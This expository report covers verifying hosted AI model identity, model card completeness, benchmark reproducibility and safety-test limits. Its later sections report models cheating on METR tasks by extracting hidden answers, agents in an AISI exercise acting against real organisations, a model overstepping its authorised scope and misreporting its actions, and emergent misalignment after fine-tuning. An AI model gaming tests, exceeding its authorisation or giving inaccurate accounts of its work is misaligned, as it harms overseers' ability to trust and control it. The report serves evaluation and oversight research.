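This confusion is worst for coding agents, programs in which a model reads files, edits them and runs commands. The provider of such a service often controls its configuration as well as its weights. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that an honest provider might use, including reasoning on and off, various system prompts and 8-bit weights. They applied six existing audit methods. Every method wrongly rejected the honest service in at least one configuration, and three of them, including the equality test of Gao and colleagues, rejected it every time reasoning was off. *KBF* (2026), a fingerprint that uses a model's repeatable wrong answers about obscure facts, handled some changes well but rejected the service in 67.5% of the audits under one reasoning preset.

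Collecting more data increases the rate of false accusations. When Lu and colleagues quadrupled the number of coding tasks, the average rate across six open-model set-ups rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. The larger sample made a real difference easier to detect, but that difference was not evidence of a change of model.

Making the test more tolerant does not help either. In the experiments with Qwen3.5-27B, three altered versions of the model, including one with its refusals removed, behaved more like the default than three of the honest configurations did. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest configuration also accepted all three altered versions.

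CertClaim instead starts from a list of configurations the provider may use. The auditor runs coding tasks on the claimed model in each configuration, gives the service the same tasks, and compares several kinds of evidence, such as the agent's choice of actions and its answers to separate questions. The service passes only if a single configuration on the list accounts for all the evidence, so a substitute can't pass by resembling one permitted configuration in its actions and another in its answers. With Lu and colleagues' own evidence for Qwen3.5-27B, comparing the service with only the default configuration produced false accusations in 68.6% of honest audits. Comparing it with all nine configurations reduced this to 1.4%.

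These results come from a preprint by the method's own developers. An auditor can use the method only if somebody has written down which configurations count as the same product. A registry entry could hold that list, but choosing what to put on it is a commercial decision. Lu and colleagues, for example, permitted 8-bit versions of Qwen3.5-27B but treated its official 4-bit version as a substitute. A provider that wrote itself a permissive list could serve a much worse product and still pass.

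An agent's actions can also serve as a fingerprint of the model running it. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks in which a command fails temporarily or a test contradicts the specification, and recorded how the agents responded. Their tool identified the correct model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent software. Accuracy fell to about 80% when the audit could also include models the tool had no record of. They cite other work in which a provider tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, and they present their results as behavioural evidence, not authentication.

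Developers sometimes release a model under a code name to gather reactions, which leaves no advertised identity to test. One did so in August 2026 with "Ox Alpha" on the marketplace OpenRouter. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, compared Ox Alpha's stated limits on input and output length with the marketplace's catalogue, which cut 422 candidates to six. Xi then sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and the candidates and compared how many tokens (text fragments) each service counted. Ox Alpha's count exceeded that of GLM-5.3 by exactly 75 on every text in the main battery, as one would expect if both split text identically and Ox Alpha had a longer hidden prompt. Three days later, the developer confirmed that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM-5.3 line. Short prompts alone would have produced three false matches. This is also the only case in which Xi's full method made a prediction that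 an official announcement later confirmed.

A provider can make its model easier for auditors to recognise. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a trusted auditor prepares a secret list of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words when it summarises its reasoning. Anyone with the auditor's key can then test whether a summary came from the advertised model. The test covers only the summary, so a provider could produce the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one.

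### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation relies on evidence from the machine running the model, whereas all these methods infer the model's identity from its behaviour. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that neither the rest of the computer nor its operator can read or alter, and can sign a statement about what is running there. NVIDIA has added this ability to its recent data-centre chips. A service could use attestation in five steps.

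1. The manufacturer builds a private signing key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. The provider loads the serving software and the weights into the protected area, and the hardware and its startup software record digests of them.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs a statement containing that number, the digests, and a fresh encryption key that exists only inside the protected area. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old statement.
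4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the digests with those in a registry.
5. The customer encrypts each prompt with the fresh key, so that only the program described in the statement can read it and reply.

A remote customer can now check this evidence against the digest in the registry, which was useless to them before. The customer can also demand the evidence for every connection, so occasionally swapping in another model no longer works.

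Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama-3-8B on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use, total output fell by 2.88% and the wait for the first fragment of an answer grew from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by about 15%. Llama-3-8B is small by commercial standards, and the test did not cover models that need many chips.

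Customers who rely on attestation trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word. They also trust that the provider, which houses the machine, has not extracted the signing key. And they need to know what the attested program does. If the serving software is secret, a matching digest would prove only that the provider is still running the same software, which might contain an instruction to pass difficult questions to another model. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software, so that outsiders can read the code and compute the expected digest. They see getting providers to offer any of this as the main obstacle.

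### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does the same job using mathematics instead of a special chip. It lets a customer check that a computation was correct without seeing the model's weights.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a digest, this fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. Software rewrites the model's arithmetic as a very large set of equations in whole numbers, which only a correct run of the model can satisfy.
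3. For each prompt, the provider runs the model and computes a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy the equations for this prompt and this answer.
4. The customer checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model. For a provider with the wrong weights, producing a proof that passes is practically impossible.

The difficulty is how long step 3 takes. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image classifier. The technique has since become much faster. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That is still far too slow for a chat service, whereas attestation adds only a few milliseconds, but it may be acceptable for an occasional audit or a test that a developer runs once per release.

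### Cards with proofs attached

Both techniques can also tie a test score to a model. For the invented model Larch, an auditor would load the weights, the 500 medical-advice requests and the scoring program into a protected area. The program runs the test, and the chip signs a statement containing the digests of all three and the result, 490 refusals. If the live service then produces an attestation with the same weights digest, a customer can tell that the score on the card belongs to the model that is answering. LMArena's visitors had no such link between the experimental Maverick and the released one.

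*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses trusted hardware to produce "verifiable property cards". A card can carry signed evidence about a model's training or accuracy, or show that a particular output came from a particular model and input. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a similar system for safety tests in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and tried it on Llama 3.1. Their system hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them.

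In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used zkSNARKs, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check, for the same purpose. The developer proves the model's output on each item of a public test and bundles the proofs with the resulting score, while keeping the weights private. Proving time grows with the length of the test. At 15 minutes per proof, Larch's 500 requests would take about five days on one machine, even if each answer needed only one run of the model. A language model runs once for every fragment of text it writes, so proving full written answers could take far longer unless the method can combine those runs.

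Such a proof shows that these weights, run by this program on this test, gave this score. It is strong evidence for the card's claims about identity and measured performance, and it does not depend on the developer's honesty. However, the proof would be equally valid if the 500 requests were all easy or if the developer had trained Larch on them, and it does not show how Larch would score on other requests. It also does not show how many other versions the developer tested first, so a company that tried 27 variants could publish a valid proof of the best score without disclosing the other 26.

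## Are model cards complete, and are their numbers right?

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can support a test score only if the developer has published one. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, read the cards of 500 popular Hugging Face models that classify the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. About 60% of the cards had no score.

### What the cards contain

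Nearly all of the most popular models have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

| Item | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
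| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

An acceptable use policy lists the uses that the developer forbids. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it, so Chae and colleagues counted these models as having none. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and counting them as having a policy would nearly double the share of models with one, to about 40%. Most Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use a model for any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that a licence like this often overrides the policy.

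The safety figure is probably too high. To measure safety documentation, Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words linked to 12 categories of risk. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes any word that begins with "capabilit". A card that contains the phrase "reasoning capabilities" therefore counts as mentioning such weapons. It also counts as mentioning information security, because that category's list includes "capabilities". These were the two most common categories, found in 256 and 288 of the models. Even a well-chosen keyword shows only that the writer raised a subject, not that the statement about it is true. Chae and colleagues also complain that many safety sections consist of general disclaimers, with no account of what the developer tested or how the model failed.

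Kadasi and colleagues had four human annotators compare each card with the 39 headings in Hugging Face's template and mark the information under each as full, partial or missing. About 68% of the cards had nothing on the training data, 85% had nothing on the training procedure, and 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations. For 23% of the models, the output was a label such as "Label 0" or "Label 1" with no key, so a user could not tell which one meant "positive".

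Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) report in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* that Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards in 2024 and found that developers completed the section on training more consistently than those on evaluation, limitations or environmental impact. Software may partly explain the difference. Half of the cards in Choi and colleagues' random sample of fine-tuned language models used a template that Hugging Face's training program fills in automatically. The program records the training settings, but a person has to write the section on limitations.

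The two surveys differ on whether popular models have better cards. In Chae and colleagues' sample, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords. The developer's identity predicted that number much better, with many such words in Meta's and Google's cards and few in Qwen's. Kadasi and colleagues found that better-documented sentiment models had more downloads, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (identical rankings would give 1). The results probably differ because of the samples. Every model in the first survey was heavily used, while in the second the top 100 models accounted for over 99.99% of downloads. Models that people use may have more complete cards than models that hardly anyone uses, even if very popular models' cards are no more complete than those of other popular models.

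### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers developers' system cards, technical reports and policies as well as their model cards. It scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data or its model's terms of use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney both scored 14.

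The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' conduct. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says they made several of them stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, at 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Finally, only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, and the team itself had to gather the information on six of the 13 companies.

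Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes 2025 as a year of declining transparency. It adds that there are few results for the most advanced models on tests of responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy.

One of the new indicators is whether a company discloses how much its training data overlap with its test questions, and no company did so adequately. If a model was trained on the test questions, it may reproduce memorised answers and do worse on new questions. An auditor who repeated the test would then get the same inflated score.

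### What the 88% figure shows

The best-known figure on the accuracy of model cards comes from Kadasi and colleagues, who state in their abstract that about 88% of model authors overstate their models' performance. This percentage applies only to models with a usable score on the card, which is at most about 200 of the 500 models.

A researcher can only check a reported score by running the same model on the same test data. Kadasi and colleagues could not do this, because almost none of the cards gave details of the evaluation dataset. Instead, they ran the models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news, and compared each model's F1 score on these with the F1 score on its card. (F1 combines the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of the texts belonging to that label that it finds, averaged here over three sentiment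 labels.) About 88% of the models scored lower on the substitute datasets than on their cards.

A model could easily score lower in another team's test even if its author reported the original result honestly. Suppose a developer trains a model on film reviews, tests it on other film reviews and reports an F1 of 0.92. If another team gets 0.65 on tweets, both numbers may be correct. The two tasks can even be in different languages. The paper cites german-sentiment-bert, which is for German text, as a popular model with poor results. It ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by performance on the easier tweets, which are in English.

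Kadasi and colleagues also collected 1,000 new comments from Reddit, mostly about politics in ten Asian countries. The average F1 was 0.41 on these comments, compared with 0.74 in the model cards. Part of this gap may come from the comments, since the human annotators often disagreed about them. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The study is therefore good evidence that scores transfer poorly to other kinds of text, and weak evidence that authors report false scores. An auditor can catch a false score by repeating the test, and requiring developers to attach a proof to each score would stop them from publishing false ones. Neither measure would help a buyer whose customers write differently from the people in the test data. That buyer needs to test the model on their own customers' messages.

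False scores may still be common. When a card gives an F1 of 0.92 without naming the dataset, nobody can check the score, so an error could go unnoticed.

### Scores without the settings

Even when the card names the test, a reader may not know how the developer ran it. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and measure, and 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

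The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations. This setting can change a score because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model reaches the limit first, it gives no answer and the scoring program marks the question wrong. The temperature, which controls randomness in sampling, was missing from 93.9%. For tests of agents, Reuel and colleagues also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits, and found neither in any record.

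Developers' own results were the least informative. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. Reuel and colleagues built the collection largely from leaderboards and community submissions, so it may lack settings that a developer gave only in a technical report, but a buyer who consults the same sources would not find them either.

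The name of a benchmark can be ambiguous too. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The score, reported by the comparison site Artificial Analysis, is for MATH-500, one of a family of mathematics tests. A reader who saw only the name MATH could mistakenly compare it with another model's score on a different test in the family.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers can rarely compare scores from different parties. When several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than 5%, the threshold that Reuel and colleagues chose. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of these differences may mean little, especially on short tests. Others could come from different test settings, but readers cannot tell without a record of those settings.

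### A true score from one training run

A score can also be accurate for the published model but misleading for the one a customer receives. Suppose the vendor of Larch trains a new copy for each client on that client's conversations. The 98% on the card is the score of the copy the vendor tested. A random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices in training, determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs that differ only in the seed can produce a good model and a useless one.

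Choi and colleagues use "recipe" to mean everything except chance that determines the result of training: the base model, the training data, the procedure and the software. They surveyed 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, 100 of them the most downloaded and the rest chosen at random from the next 4,900. Four models had no card. None of the other 296 cards gave the share of training runs that fail, and only three gave results from more than one run. Two publishers disclosed that they had released the best of three runs.

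Choi and colleagues measured how often training fails on one task, detecting made-up answers to questions. They ran 36 training recipes 59 times each, for 2,124 runs in total, and counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. With one recipe, based on the language model RoBERTa-large, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, several of them with scores close to guessing. The average for that recipe was 0.884, though almost no individual run scored that. A failed detector may flag nothing, and its user could easily conclude that every answer was sound.

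Reporting the average would not solve the problem, because 15 of the 27 recipes with an average above 0.70 failed more than one time in ten. Choi and colleagues propose counting the failures instead and calculating how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

The calculation is simplest when no run fails. If each run fails with probability β, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is

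(1 − β)^N.

Five successful runs in a row are weak evidence that a recipe is reliable, because a recipe that fails 37% of the time would still produce them about one time in ten (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). To show with 90% confidence that a recipe fails at most one time in ten, a publisher needs 22 runs without a failure, because 0.9²² is just below 0.10. With 59 runs and no failures, the 90% upper limit on the failure rate falls to 3.8%. With three failures in those 59 runs, the limit is 11%, so the recipe narrowly misses the one-in-ten standard even though it failed only 5% of the time.

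A good result may not carry over to new data. A recipe based on BERT-base, an older and smaller model, never failed in 59 runs on the original task. When Choi and colleagues used the same recipe to train a detector for made-up statements in dialogue, it failed in 20 of 29 runs. For the same reason, Larch's vendor would need new runs for each client if one client's conversations were unlike another's.

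Someone who downloads the published file does not face this risk, because they receive the weights that produced the score. The experiments also come from a preprint and mainly cover one kind of task. Failure rates may be quite different for a chat model, but a reader would not find them in the surveyed cards.

### Cards written by software

Software could fill in the fields that people leave blank. Hugging Face's training software already fills in the training settings and the evaluation score of a single run.

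Language models can take on more of the writing. Kadasi and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Liu and colleagues to generate whole model cards in this way. Auto-BenchmarkCards, a system that documents benchmarks, shows how such a generator can work. As Reuel and colleagues describe it, the software

1. extracts information from catalogues of tests, Hugging Face folders and published papers;
2. has a language model arrange this information under fixed headings;
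3. checks that the statements in the result are factually consistent.

Reuel and colleagues used the cards it produced for 211 of their 635 benchmarks.

Such a system can save a lot of copying and find facts that a developer has published somewhere other than the card, but it cannot recover facts that nobody has published. If the developers of Larch never wrote down where its 40,000 conversations came from, a generator has to leave the field blank or guess. A fluent guess is worse than a blank, because the reader cannot see that anything is missing. Similarly, if the consistency check compares the card with the developer's own paper, it will miss an exaggeration that appears in both.

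When researchers gathered information for the Transparency Index on companies that had not sent reports, they used an AI agent to look for disclosures they might have missed. Wan and colleagues report that the agent helped, but that people still had to review every item it found.

### Evidence that cards help

The evidence on adoption is the correlation between documentation and downloads among sentiment models. Kadasi and colleagues point out that good cards may attract users, or that developers whose models already have many users may document them more carefully. Card completeness was only weakly correlated with model performance, with a rank correlation of at most 0.23 on the three substitute datasets.

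There is better evidence that requests for documentation change what developers do. For the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, the team asked companies to report on each of the 100 indicators. The companies that took part disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, according to Wan and colleagues, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. This shows that companies will disclose more when someone asks them specific questions and publishes the answers. The Index does not measure whether they also built their models more carefully.

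Least is known about whether users make better decisions. Reuel and colleagues interviewed engineers, evaluators and people in policy roles about their evaluation cards, and most reactions were favourable. One interviewee called the time saved "huge". These are opinions about the tool, and the team has not yet done its planned study of how people use it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform consumers. They reply that model card readers are technically skilled, which is plausible for engineers but less so for a manager choosing a product.

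### Proposed repairs

Three recent proposals would add information that current cards lack. They differ in which claims an outsider could then check.

| Proposal | What it adds | What an outsider could check | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety card (Chae and colleagues) | The models and data that influenced this one, how the developer trained it to refuse requests, and its responses to several kinds of harmful request | The test results, if the developer publishes the test; the training history only with access to the developer's records | The weights, the test requests and the scoring method |
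| Evaluation card (Reuel and colleagues) | The exact benchmark and measure, the settings, and who ran the test | The score, by repeating the test | Access to the model and the test |
| Recipe card (Choi and colleagues) | The number of training runs, the number that failed, and the standard for failure | The failure rate of the training procedure | The training data and enough computing power to repeat some runs |

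The safety card would improve most on today's disclaimers. Its template has separate fields for how the model responds to a direct harmful request, a reworded one, a request framed as fiction, a gradual escalation over several messages, and deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards. The developer also records the size of the test, who or what judged the answers, and the date. Larch's 98% refusal rate would then split into several rates, and a buyer might learn that the model refuses blunt questions about doses but answers them when they are framed as fiction.

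Other parts of the template are weaker. A developer can tick a box such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks", which is a general promise about behaviour with no stated conditions. The template identifies the model only by name and version, so a reader cannot tie the results to a particular file. Adding a digest of the weights would fix this with very little effort. Chae and colleagues state in the template, though, that the card does not guarantee safe use and that its results do not apply to modified versions of the model.

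Recipe cards take more computation, since a publisher has to train the model at least 22 times to support a claim of one failure in ten. On the hardware Choi and colleagues used, 59 runs took under seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for a model with 14 billion weights. An auditor could repeat a few of the runs and become suspicious if many failed, but nobody outside the publisher could confirm that it had counted every run.

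All three proposals depend on developers to supply unflattering facts. Choi and colleagues concede that publishers gain little from advertising their failures, and expect adoption to come from hubs that change their default templates and buyers who insist on the information. Experience with evaluation cards supports this view. The cards have an optional field for stating whether a benchmark is still maintained, and developers had not filled it in for any of 635 benchmarks.

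## What do test results say about behaviour that was not tested?

Even a complete and accurate model card describes only how the model responded to the requests that testers sent. Suppose the vendor trains Larch version 8 and sends it 10,000 different requests for dosing advice, and it refuses every one. The vendor can truthfully report no failures in 10,000 trials on the card, but a buyer wants to know how often the model could still fail in use.

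The formula that Choi and colleagues applied to training runs also gives an upper limit here. If the model fails on a fraction r of requests, the 95% limit is the value of r at which n independent trials would all come out clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost equal to −r, so

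r ≈ 3/n.

With 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, because a model with any higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. On a service that handles ten million such requests a day, the result is therefore consistent with anything from zero to 3,000 failures daily. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and at that rate the service would still fail ten times a day.

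The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the test requests resemble real ones, that the system stays the same, and that the person or program grading the answers is reliable. Researchers have documented failures of all four assumptions.

### Whether the test resembles real use

Testers can easily run many trials by repeating the same questions, but those trials are not independent, because failures depend heavily on the question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next fragment of text, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. The team then sampled 10,000 answers per request, and 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

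The other 81 or so requests produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts each. Testing only those would give about 810,000 trials without a harmful answer, and the formula would put the failure rate below one in 270,000. That limit would not apply to other requests, because the test would cover only about 81 different ones.

Test questions can also differ from the ones users ask. Developers often choose prompts that have caused trouble before, which helps them find faults but gives a poor estimate of how common those faults are. Models can often recognise such prompts as tests and may then behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried replaying real conversations instead.

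1. They sampled ChatGPT conversations whose users allowed this use of their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model wrote the next reply.
3. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind became the forecast.
4. After the release, they graded real traffic in the same way and compared the rates.

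When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those categories, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

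For GPT-5.4, the replay method's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed, but among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method was more accurate for eight. OpenAI has continued to use the method. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts based on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, and the company mentions a simulation of more than 54,000 such tasks.

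The choice of test scenario can reverse a comparison between two models. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task strays beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Later that month, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that those earlier models included GPT-5.6 Sol and that the tests attacked no real systems.

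Both results may be correct, because GPT-6 Astra may stay within bounds in the situations OpenAI constructed and overstep them in AISI's. A card with only one of the two results would mislead readers about which model is safer. How much the 0% shows also depends on the number of attempts, since 100 attempts without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%, and 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%.

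### How the scoring rule changes the result

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026).

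METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. A grader that checked only whether the final answer was right would have given the model credit for both.

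| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Well beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Any cheating that METR missed may count as success in all three rows.

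METR used other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. A registry that recorded only "time horizon: 11.3 hours" would omit both the scoring rule and METR's warning about it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

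Few developers can run three million trials for every kind of failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative. A prompt that has produced only harmless answers may still have a small probability, p, of producing a harmful one, and p is much higher for some prompts than for others. The method extrapolates from the prompts with the highest p.

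1. The tester estimates p for each prompt, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful text or by sampling many answers.
2. The tester converts p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, the tester plots ln S against ψ, where S is the fraction of prompts that score higher than ψ, and fits a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, the tester sets S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converts this score back into a probability.

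Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mainly with Claude models. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the clean trials alone would have given no estimate for the worst prompt.

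The forecast assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small test may contain no example of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

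One proposal is to fine-tune the model until forecasts of its behaviour become accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a median factor of only 3.3 for one small model.

Other methods estimate the probability of a particular harmful output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where sampling answers would take too much computation. One technique in the paper divides the rare event into stages, estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiplies the results. Nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each would give one in a billion. The tester must specify the harmful output in advance, so the technique cannot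 reveal a failure nobody has thought of.

Replaying conversations can reveal unexpected failures, but only fairly common ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Why a result expires

A limit on the failure rate applies only to the system the developers tested, which may differ from the live service even at launch. Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times as high.

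To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using the same model. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live service, and the researchers suspect the software that generated the replies. If the test environment had matched the live service exactly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

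The rates also changed after release. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the variation came from users and how much from the company's changes.

Fine-tuning can undo tested behaviour even if the new training data seem unrelated to it. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not disclose. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate depends on which questions the researchers picked, but a safety score for the original model would not have predicted these answers from the fine-tuned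 one.

New tools create failures that a test of written answers cannot detect. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release and has caught agents calling tools incorrectly. For safety, tools that change records return invented responses during the simulations, so the tests do not cover what happens in the real databases. If the vendor let Larch issue refunds, such a test might show that Larch calls the refund tool correctly but miss a fault that pays the customer twice.

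An AI Security Institute (AISI) exercise in July 2026 shows how much an agent's behaviour in a test can depend on the access it has. AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks, where the agents had to find a protected piece of data. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters on cyber requests. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The agents could not have taken these actions in a test on a sealed network.

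The figure of 10 in 122 also does not measure how often the models fail for customers, because the two models responsible, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were not on sale in the configurations tested. The agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, which OpenAI says AISI considers a possible cause of the failures.

Users' behaviour may change even if the system stays the same. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations, which are several years old, instead of recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Some attackers also change their prompts after seeing how a model responds. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against such attackers, who would violate the assumption behind both those forecasts and the 3/n limit.

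### What a failed test can do

Tests are much better at showing that a fault exists than at showing that none does. One confirmed answer about doses disproves the claim that Larch "will not give dosing advice", no matter how many refusals the vendor has collected. The vendor can then fix the model or withhold it.

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without asking and had not always reported accurately what it had done. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety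 Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

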